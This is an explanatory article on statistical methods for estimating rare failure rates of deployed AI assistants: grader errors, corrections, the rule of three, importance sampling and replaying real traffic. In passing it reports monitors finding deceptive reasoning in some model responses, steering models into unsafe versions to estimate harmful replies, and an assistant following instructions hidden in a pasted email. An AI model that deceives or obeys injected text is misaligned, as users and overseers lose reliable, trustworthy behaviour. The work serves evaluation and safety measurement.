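Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a balanced test set of 500 invented rules and 500 sound replies, it flags 450 of the inventions and five of the sound replies, so its precision is 99%. In a month of real traffic with tidy pages, the same grader gives these results:

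| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | 2,538 | 282 | 2,820 |
| Sound conversation | 9,972 | 987,208 | 997,180 |
| All | 12,510 | 987,490 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 1.25% of the traffic, more than four times the true rate, and only 20% of the conversations it flags are real failures. Its error rates are the same as before, but sound conversations now outnumber failures by about 350 to one. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

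Published measurements have the same problem. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to search real chat logs for mistreatment. The list for hate matched 100 messages per million, but only 1.3% of the matches that a model checked were correct. That leaves one or two real cases per million, and the paper excludes the category from its interpretation.

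A model can be a much worse grader than the one in this example. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on 465 harmless conversations between people and AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. Even at 3%, a grader would wrongly flag about 30,000 support conversations a month, more than ten times the number of invented rules.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works for graders. Let R be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity, a its false-positive rate and p the share of conversations it flags. With these symbols, the earlier formula for the share flagged becomes

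p = sR + a(1 − R)

Solving for R gives

R = (p − a) / (s − a)

For the support assistant, this is (1.251% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.282%, which is the true rate.

The formula subtracts the false alarms. Since these make up 80% of the flags, a small error in the false-positive rate a causes a large error in the corrected rate R. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1.2% on real traffic instead of the 1% measured on the test set. The grader then flags 1.45% of conversations. The company still uses 1% in the formula and gets a corrected rate of about 0.51%, almost twice the true one.

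If the real false-positive rate were 0.7%, the corrected rate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often a paper's reviewers make similar comments, and set negative results to zero. For the support assistant, such a zero would mean only that the grader flagged no more conversations than the assumed false-positive rate would produce by itself.

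The false-positive rate will probably be different on real traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built detectors that read a model's internal signals to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Detectors trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones, so they measured false alarms separately on random long inputs from real traffic. The support company's test conversations may also be shorter and tidier than its customers' conversations.

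Grader errors also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model grade two others on biology questions. The correction divides by s − a, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The interval for the lower value included zero, so the grader may have been no better than chance on those answers. Fiedler also found a case where using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse. A company that replaces its assistant's model should therefore measure the grader's errors again.

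Even a perfectly representative test set has to be large. If the company measured the 1% on 1,000 sound conversations, the exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. Correcting with values in that interval gives a failure rate anywhere from zero to 0.86%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

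[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − R)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + R² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²

n is the number of conversations the model graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and failed conversations that people labelled to measure the grader's errors. When failures are rare, R² is tiny and the last term adds little. The company would do best to label about 117 sound conversations for every failed one. It would need to label about 48,000 sound ones to narrow the interval to roughly 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate.

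### Checking the flags by hand

A cheaper method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations from real traffic. This measures the grader's precision where it matters. Multiplying the share flagged by the precision gives the failures that the grader caught, and dividing by the sensitivity adds those it missed:

R = p × precision / s

When the real false-positive rate is 1.2%, the grader flags 1.45% of conversations with a precision of 17.5%. The formula gives the correct failure rate, 1.45% × 17.5% / 90% = 0.282%, even though the company never learned the false-positive rate. If people read 500 flagged conversations and confirm 88, the uncertainty in the precision gives an interval of about 0.23% to 0.34% for the failure rate.

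The formula also shows that the flagged share is higher than the true share whenever precision is lower than sensitivity. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a model to find conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves. The model's sensitivity was 78% and its precision was 35%, so the paper treats the flagged share as a "noisy upper bound". According to the formula, the true share is about 45% of the flagged share.

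A monitor's precision on one model's responses can't be assumed to hold for another's. AEI, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's, using a monitor with 81% precision and 84% sensitivity. Suppose both rates are the share of responses the monitor flagged, uncorrected for its errors, and the precision was measured on o3's responses. The false-positive rate would then be about 1%. If it were the same for GPT-5-thinking, nearly half of that model's flags would be false alarms, and the corrected rates would be 4.6% for o3 and 1.4% for GPT-5-thinking.

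Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations learn nothing about the failures a grader misses. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) checked what four psychological-risk detectors flagged in real conversations. It reports precision from 66% to 97% on one collection, but explains that it cannot estimate sensitivity or prevalence because people labelled only what the detectors had flagged.

### Planted failures in live traffic

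The company can estimate the missing sensitivity by planting known failures. It can copy 200 conversations without failures from real traffic, edit a reply in each copy to include an invented refund rule, and feed the copies into its monitoring system among the real conversations. Customers never see the copies, and the graders don't know which they are. If 180 appear as failures in the final report, the system's estimated sensitivity is 90%, with an exact 95% interval of 85% to 94%. The company must then use a private record of the planted cases to remove them from the count.

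This tests the whole chain, including the logs, the grader and the program that turns its grades into a report. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) show why the grader alone isn't enough. They studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

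In 125 of 220 conversations, the grader model wrote notes about suspected bugs. None of these notes reached the gate, because its programmers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Testing the grader alone would have shown that it noticed many problems, but the sensitivity of the whole chain was close to zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't correct such a result. If the gate catches nothing and raises no false alarms, p, s and a are all zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

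The ordering assistant was in real use, but a program generated the test conversations, which were designed to include many difficult situations. The 23 defects therefore don't give a production failure rate either.

Suppose the planted rules are more blatant than the assistant's own, so that the monitoring system catches 90% of the planted inventions but only 60% of the natural ones. With a correctly measured false-positive rate of 1%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give 0.19% instead of 0.282%. This error is smaller than the one caused by mismeasuring the false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the company can reduce it by modeling its planted rules on inventions people have found in real conversations, including some the grader missed.

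### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

If the company doesn't trust its planted failures, it can have people label a random sample of ordinary conversations. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines these labels with a model's grades on a much larger sample. It takes the share that the model flags and subtracts the model's average error:

R = share flagged in the large sample − average of (model grade − human label) in the small sample

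Grades and labels are 1 for a conversation with an invented rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model grades 95,000 conversations and flags 1.45% of them. People label another 5,000 from the same traffic and find invented rules in 14, while the model flags 73 of these. The model's average error is (73 − 14)/5,000 = 1.18%, and subtracting that from 1.45% gives an estimated rate of 0.27%. Because the company has measured the model's errors on its own traffic, it doesn't need a separate figure for sensitivity or false positives.

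Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction when people label a random part of the same data. They also describe a tuned version, which starts from the human labels and gives the model's grades only as much weight as their accuracy justifies:

R = share of failures in the human labels + λ × (share flagged in the large sample − share flagged in the small sample)

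The weight λ is the one that makes the variance as small as possible. Putting the support assistant's numbers into the formulas from Chen and colleagues gives these standard errors, with a true rate of 0.282% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 5,000 human labels | 0.18 |
| Basic PPI | 0.16 |
| The 5,000 human labels alone | 0.075 |
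| Tuned PPI | 0.069 |

The grader model's 95,000 grades make the estimate worse in two of the three methods that use them. Its false positives far outnumber real failures, so they add more noise than the extra data removes. Tuned PPI avoids this, but it improves the estimate only as much as 17% more human labels would. If the grader's false-positive rate were 0.1%, tuned PPI would improve the estimate as much as having about 2.6 times as many human labels. For rare failures, reducing the grader's false positives is therefore more useful than grading more conversations.

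Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, finding that corrected model grades have the greatest advantage over human labels when the true rate is near one half. In their comparison of answers from different chatbots, none of the seven graders was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

PPI also requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of the traffic. On a balanced set of planted failures, the grader's average error would be half its false-positive rate of 1.2% minus half its false-negative rate of 10%, or −4.4%. Subtracting this from the 1.45% of traffic that the grader flags gives about 5.9%, roughly 20 times the true rate. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can use such a set, provided that the grader's error rates are the same on the set as on the traffic.

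All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people miss failures too. When two reviewers independently read 80 of the coffee assistant's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9. Zhang, Wang and Lei report that seven of the reviewers' eight disagreements were over real defects that one reviewer had missed.

### Published rates

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts OpenAI's 0.07% figure on distress into about 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million users. OpenAI publishes no sample size, grader error rates or confidence intervals with its estimates, and warns that they may change materially. If its detectors wrongly flagged 0.01% of users, 80,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives.

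The figures describe what users wrote, so in the formula for R they are shares of traffic, not failure rates. For bad replies, OpenAI gives only the reduction since an earlier version of GPT-5, which can be compared with the two versions' scores on OpenAI's hard tests.

| Area | Reduction in production traffic | Bad replies on the hard test, old to new | Reduction on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
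| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% |

The reduction measured on the hard test was about right for suicide and self-harm but too large for the other two categories. Without an absolute rate in production, readers can't calculate how many users received a bad reply.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. A larger model graded the rest on a scale from none to severe.

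The large model flagged 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. It flagged 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) for signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs.

This interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it covers only sampling error. A false-positive rate of 0.05% could by itself produce the whole 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the large model's grades were within one level of a human's, but a grade of severe instead of moderate also counts as within one level, so this figure can't show whether false positives explain the rate. Other errors make the measured rate too low. The small model kept only about 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and users don't always return to say that they acted on a false belief. Sharma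 and colleagues therefore call the rates of actual distortion a likely lower bound.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of topics in the traffic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

Potts and Sudhof report a far higher rate because they counted failures of every kind, including answers that missed what the user wanted. They used a model to check 100,000 conversations and found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these cases the failure was *invisible*, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

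The 79% is partly due to short conversations. Users wrote only one message in 63% of the conversations and so had no opportunity to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

The overall failure rate is also uncertain. Two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but they worked from the same summary of each conversation, which made agreement easier. When they worked from the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and Potts and Sudhof don't correct the rate for grader errors.

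The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures remained invisible. The grader could account for some of this fall. It was far more capable than the older models, but it was one of the newer ones and may miss the kinds of errors they make.

### Why collections of incidents don't give a rate

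Public collections of incidents contain real failures, but not the total number of conversations needed to calculate a failure rate. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gathers 36 incidents from court documents, company reports, news stories and similar public sources. In one that closely resembles the support assistant's failure, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He took the case to a tribunal and won, which proves that such failures happen and can cost a company money. The collection doesn't include how many conversations the chatbot had, or how many passengers received the same answer and never complained.

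Bajaj classifies 19 of the 36 incidents, or 53%, as silent, because no alert went off and someone discovered the problem in another way. This percentage can't be applied to all AI failures, because a failure that nobody discovers can't enter the collection, and Bajaj acknowledges that minor failures rarely reach court documents. Five of the 19 are failures of evaluation systems, which are silent by Bajaj's definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

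A larger collection has the same problem, and sorting it automatically adds classification errors. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to assign incidents to a list of security risks. Its precision ranged from 93% for one risk to 13% for another, so the uncorrected counts can't even be used to rank the risks by how often they appear in the collection. Incident reports are more useful for finding failure modes that an evaluator has overlooked.

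### What production data leave out

Privacy rules and customers' choices limit what a company can sample. Suppose 20% of the support assistant's conversations come from customers who don't allow the company to analyse them. If the assistant fails in 0.28% of the other conversations and three times as often in these, the true overall rate is 0.39%, but even a very large sample will give an estimate of about 0.28%. Comparing the two groups on facts that the company may still use, such as language or conversation length, can reveal some differences.

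Privacy also makes grades harder to check. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that lets models read conversations and gives researchers only grades and summaries of groups of conversations. This protects users, but researchers can't open every flagged conversation to see whether the model graded it correctly. A company can ask some customers for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may not be typical.

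Like the traffic mix, failure rates go out of date, and an average over several months can hide a sudden increase. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.4's traffic over two weeks but GPT-5's over about three months, so differences between the two could partly reflect the season or changes in the users. If the company improves its grader between two measurements, it should regrade some of the old conversations so it can tell a change in the assistant from a change in the measurement.

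A production measurement covers only the failures that the grader checks for and that the records can reveal. The company can look for unknown failure modes by having people read some unflagged conversations without a checklist, consulting the policy documents and tool logs as they read.

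## Estimating failures too rare for a random sample

Some failures are so rare that even a large random sample of production traffic will probably contain none. Suppose that once in a million conversations, the support assistant reveals one customer's personal details to another. This happens about once a month, and each case could lead to a complaint to a regulator. A random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such leak.

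### The rule of three

A sample with no failures still limits how common the failure can be. If the true rate is R, a random sample of n conversations contains no failures with probability (1 − R)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − R)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − R) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small R, ln(1 − R) is very close to −R, so

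R ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. With no leaks in 100,000 conversations, the upper limit is 30 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. To lower the limit to one per million, the company would need three million conversations without a leak. Checking them would take people 150,000 hours at three minutes each.

A precise estimate takes even more data than an upper limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is right 99.999% of the time, so its failure rate R is 10⁻⁵. The standard error of a rate measured on n samples is about √(R/n), so reducing the error to a tenth of R takes ten million samples.

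The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only 60% of them, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

### Noticing a new kind of failure

An auditor searching for failure modes that nobody has described yet may well overlook a single odd reply among hundreds of thousands. Williams and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold for their audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic, assuming that it would detect a new kind of failure if that failure appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the usual 5% chance of error equally among them.

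The threshold is the rate at which a sample has only a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten cases of a new kind of failure. The expected number of cases at that rate is about 20, so the threshold is 20/n, where n is the number of sampled replies. With about 700,000 replies, it is 0.00286%.

The rule of three would give 0.00043% for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten cases. The threshold would be 15.7/n with that requirement and only one possible new kind, and 5.3/n with ten possible kinds but only one case required.

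The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, any new kind probably had a rate below 0.00286%. In a service with a billion replies a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen about 28,000 times a day.

The weakest assumption is that the audit has perfect recall, meaning it never misses a new kind of failure with ten or more cases in the sample. The only evidence for this is that Williams and colleagues found their method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common. If the audit detected only half the cases of a new failure and needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to 0.0057%.

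### Sampling where failures are likely

A company can find more rare failures by looking where they are most likely. Suppose the support company has an archive of 20 million conversations, or 20 months of traffic, with 20 leaks in it. A fast program gives each reply a screening score based on how many names, addresses and order numbers it contains. Most high-scoring replies are harmless, since customers often ask about their own orders. But 16 of the 20 leaks are in the highest-scoring 0.1% of conversations. The other four leaks contain no obvious personal details. One of them, for example, mentions "the ring your husband ordered".

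The company reads all 20,000 conversations in the top 0.1% and a random 20,000 from the rest:

| | Top 0.1% | Remaining 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the archive | 20,000 | 19,980,000 |
| Leaks in the archive | 16 | 4 |
| Conversations read | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Leaks the company can expect to find | 16 | 0.004 |
| Contribution to the overall rate, per million | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 95% upper limit on that contribution, per million | 1.3 | 150 |

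A uniform sample of 20,000 conversations from the whole archive would contain 0.02 leaks on average, so the screening score makes the search 800 times as productive. The 16 leaks also give a useful lower limit on the leak rate of about 0.5 per million, the bottom of the 95% interval.

The upper limit is much less useful. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 20,000 conversations puts the upper limit for the rest of the traffic at 150 per million. If the company had read 40,000 conversations at random and found no leaks, its upper limit would have been 75 per million. Screening raised the limit because it moved half the reading to a slice that makes up only 0.1% of the traffic.

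To combine the two parts into one estimate, the company weights each leak by the inverse of its chance of selection. A leak found in the top slice counts once, because the company read the whole slice, while one found in the remainder counts 999 times, because the company read only one in 999 of those conversations. If it finds the 16 leaks in the top slice and none elsewhere, the estimate is 0.8 per million. If it also finds one in the remainder, the estimate rises to about 51 per million.

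The second result has a probability of only 0.4%, but it is large enough to bring the average over many repetitions to one per million, the true rate. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. But the company will almost always get 0.8 per million, which is too low, and nothing in its sample will reveal the error.

The company could correct the estimate by planting leaks, as it can when testing its monitoring system, and counting how many score in the top 0.1%. But people probably wouldn't think to plant the kinds of leaks that the score misses.

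OpenAI has a tool for this kind of search called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI says it combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find "high-value data for evaluation". Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns such a list into a probability. The name suggests a repeated cycle in which the slow reasoning model labels some conversations and the fast classifier uses those labels to choose the next ones. Estimating the failure rate in whatever traffic LASER starts from still requires the same weighting of the selected conversations by their chance of selection.

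### Importance sampling

Several recent methods apply the same correction to computer-generated inputs or replies. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate under a distribution p but draws from another distribution, q, chosen to make failures common. Each failure x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), so a failure that q produces 1,000 times as often as p does counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average weight over all draws, counting successes as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under p.

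q must be able to produce every failure that p can, because weighting can't account for failures that q never produces. The result is a failure rate under p, so it is a deployment failure rate only if p describes production traffic, which it usually doesn't in the methods below.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea in a setting simple enough to check the results. They used three small models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random words in capitals. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, and they kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each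 estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling, in two versions. One makes input tokens more common if they raise the target token's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs with a high score.
- Extrapolation from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better version splits that activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand real samples thus become a million artificial ones.

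Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of extrapolation. The random walk did better on larger models, where combinations of tokens presumably matter more. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and someone estimating the rate of a real rare failure wouldn't have those probabilities.

They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

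### Searching for inputs that cause errors

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on school mathematics problems. They filled in templates with different names and numbers to produce about 100,000 problems per template. A model failed a problem if most of its attempts gave the wrong answer.

The failures were heavily concentrated on particular values. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, and the model's typical mistake was multiplying 35 by 43 incorrectly.

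To exploit this, Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Start with every value for each blank equally likely.
2. Sample some problems and keep those that the model gets wrong.
3. Make the values in the failed problems more likely, weighting each failure to correct for how the problems were sampled.
4. Repeat, then use the final distribution for importance sampling.

They mix some of the original distribution into the final one so that no weight becomes extreme. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, for example, no failure can have a weight above 10.

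The method's largest gain was for Gemini on one template, where it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. On one template, it also distinguished between two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.061% of problems and gpt-oss-20b on 0.025%.

These rates are still far above the 0.001% that "five nines" refers to. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few observed failures, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when failures are extremely rare. The algorithm may have trouble starting when failures are that rare, because it learns only from failures. If the true rate is 10⁻⁵ and each round samples 10,000 problems, a round has a 90% chance of finding no failure and leaving the distribution unchanged.

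The failure rates assume that all values for the blanks are equally common. Real users might ask about halves and quarters far more often than sevenths, and most don't ask about juggling balls. In an online summary of the work, Kim, Gu and colleagues nevertheless warn that a benchmark score of 99.9% hides "a risk of 1,000 failures per million real-world queries". That conversion is valid only if real queries are as hard for the model as the benchmark's.

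### Rare replies to a single question

A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives a bad reply, even to a common input. For example, a model may answer the same question safely a thousand times and then give a harmful answer the next time.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

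Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built a deliberately unsafe version of each model to use as q. They recorded the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then added the average difference to its activity while it wrote, a technique called *activation steering*. They sampled replies from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. Strong steering makes harmful replies more common, but it can also produce replies that the original model would hardly ever write, which have tiny weights and add little information. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the unsafe version with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words. They found the best settings beforehand, using a tenth of the requests.

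The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and it worked for both.

The comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. For those requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03%, which is consistent with almost any tiny estimate.

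Each estimate applies to one exact wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A company that measured the risk for one phrasing of a common question could therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude when customers word the question differently.

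Angell and colleagues say that an extremely valuable next step would be to model ordinary users' prompts and estimate failure rates on them. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a company that rents its model from a laboratory usually can't use the method.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe version. They pause at intervals and give more of the sampling budget to unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure, which they identify using signals from inside the model. In the standard form of this technique, if an unfinished reply is split into four copies, each gets a quarter of its weight, so the total probability stays the same. On safety-related tasks, the method was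 more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's internal signals, and its estimates are for the prompts in those tasks.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures without first finding the inputs that cause them. They estimate each test question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply contains the failure. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more questions.

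Suppose the riskiest question in a typical set of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The method assumes it will shrink by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, for 10,000 questions and 10^−1.69, or 2%, for 100,000.

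In mathematical terms, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that, among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions with a score above ψ follows a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the expected highest score among n questions. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples, justifies using this shape because the upper tails of a wide class of distributions approach it.

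Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply.

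The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest ten. In a smaller test that used sampled replies instead of one fixed sentence, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

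The highest elicitation probability is not a failure rate. It describes the single riskiest question, whereas the deployment failure rate is the average over all of them. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among n questions:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single question is very risky. If a million conversations each have a one-in-a-million chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they were based on 1,000 requests.

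All the forecasts assume that the test questions and the later questions come from the same distribution. In this experiment, both came from a model told to try to obtain dangerous instructions, so the results don't describe ordinary use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. The support company could do this by taking a random sample of real conversations and generating many replies to each. The forecast would then apply to the company's own traffic, as long as that traffic stays the same. It would also depend on which ten conversations were the riskiest in the sample.

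Evaluators can also construct a distribution over whole conversations. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* links prompts with related meanings into a network and treats a conversation as a path through it. Different ways of choosing the path represent attackers with different abilities. The resulting probability of harm accounts for earlier messages, which a test with single questions can't do. But this probability depends on which prompts are in the network and how the simulated attacker moves between them, and neither is measured from real users' behavior.

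### Failures that past traffic can't contain

Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators who sample past conversations could look for rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the resulting bias. They warn that this won't be enough if a new model has abilities that old conversations don't bring out.

Suppose the support company gives its assistant a tool that pays refunds directly. Until now, the worst the assistant could do was promise money that staff would refuse to pay. With the new tool, it could refund the wrong order, pay twice after a connection error, or follow instructions hidden in an email that a customer pastes into the chat. The archive of 20 million conversations contains no examples of these failures. It also contains few of the requests that lead to them, because customers had no reason to ask the old assistant to pay them. Importance sampling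 cannot estimate how often these failures will occur by reweighting past conversations, because they have zero probability in the past traffic.

The company therefore has to construct the situations. It can build a fictional shop with an imitation payment tool and write conversations in which, for example, a customer has two similar orders. If the assistant refunds the wrong order in 10 of 500 such conversations, its conditional failure rate is about 2%. The company doesn't yet know how common these conversations will be, but it can calculate the overall failure rate for different shares of traffic. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, the assistant will refund the wrong order in about 20 of every million conversations, and if they make up 1%, in about 200.

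The company can measure these shares instead of assuming them by first releasing the tool to a small random group of customers. If it checks the first 30,000 conversations and finds no wrong refund, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 100 per million. That limit applies to customers who are still new to the tool. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model may change their requests in response to its behavior. The first 30,000 conversations may end before anyone has learned how to get a refund they aren't owed.

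## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs an older model can estimate how often a new model will fail before exposing any customers to it in a trial release. The company takes conversations that customers had with the old model, deletes one of the old model's replies from each, and has the new model write that reply instead. The share of new replies that contain a failure is a forecast of the failure rate after release. OpenAI uses this method on its own models and calls it *deployment simulation*.

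### The five steps

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps. For the support assistant, they would look like this:

1. Sample real openings. The company draws customer messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers each message with the instructions, policy documents and tools it would have in production.
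3. Audit the replies for new failures. A program reads them in search of kinds of failure that the company doesn't yet track.
4. Freeze the graders and the forecasts. The company adds any new failure to its list, fixes the grading instructions for every failure, and records the share of replies that contain each one.
5. Check after release. The company runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with its forecasts.

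The last step makes it possible to check the test, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Williams and colleagues write in a forum post about the work that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

In terms of the formula for R, the forecast combines the old model's traffic with the new model's failure rates:

forecast = w₁(old) f₁(new) + w₂(old) f₂(new) + … + wₙ(old) fₙ(new)

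Nobody has to define the types or measure their shares, because a random sample of conversations already contains them in the right proportions.

Suppose the support company is still considering the new model. It failed half as often as the current model on the company's test set but, with tidy pages, would give nearly twice as many customers an invented rule. If each conversation has five replies and each failed conversation contains one invented rule, replaying 100,000 customer messages should produce about 56 invented rules from the current model and 105 from the new one. The company would learn before release that the model with the better test result would do worse with customers.

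The replay is still an approximation. If the old model promised a 60-day refund two messages earlier, the new model has to continue from a promise it might not have made. The replay also stops after one reply, because the customer's actual next message was a response to the old reply. It therefore gives a failure rate per reply and could miss failures that develop over several replies. Williams and colleagues simulated more than one reply in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

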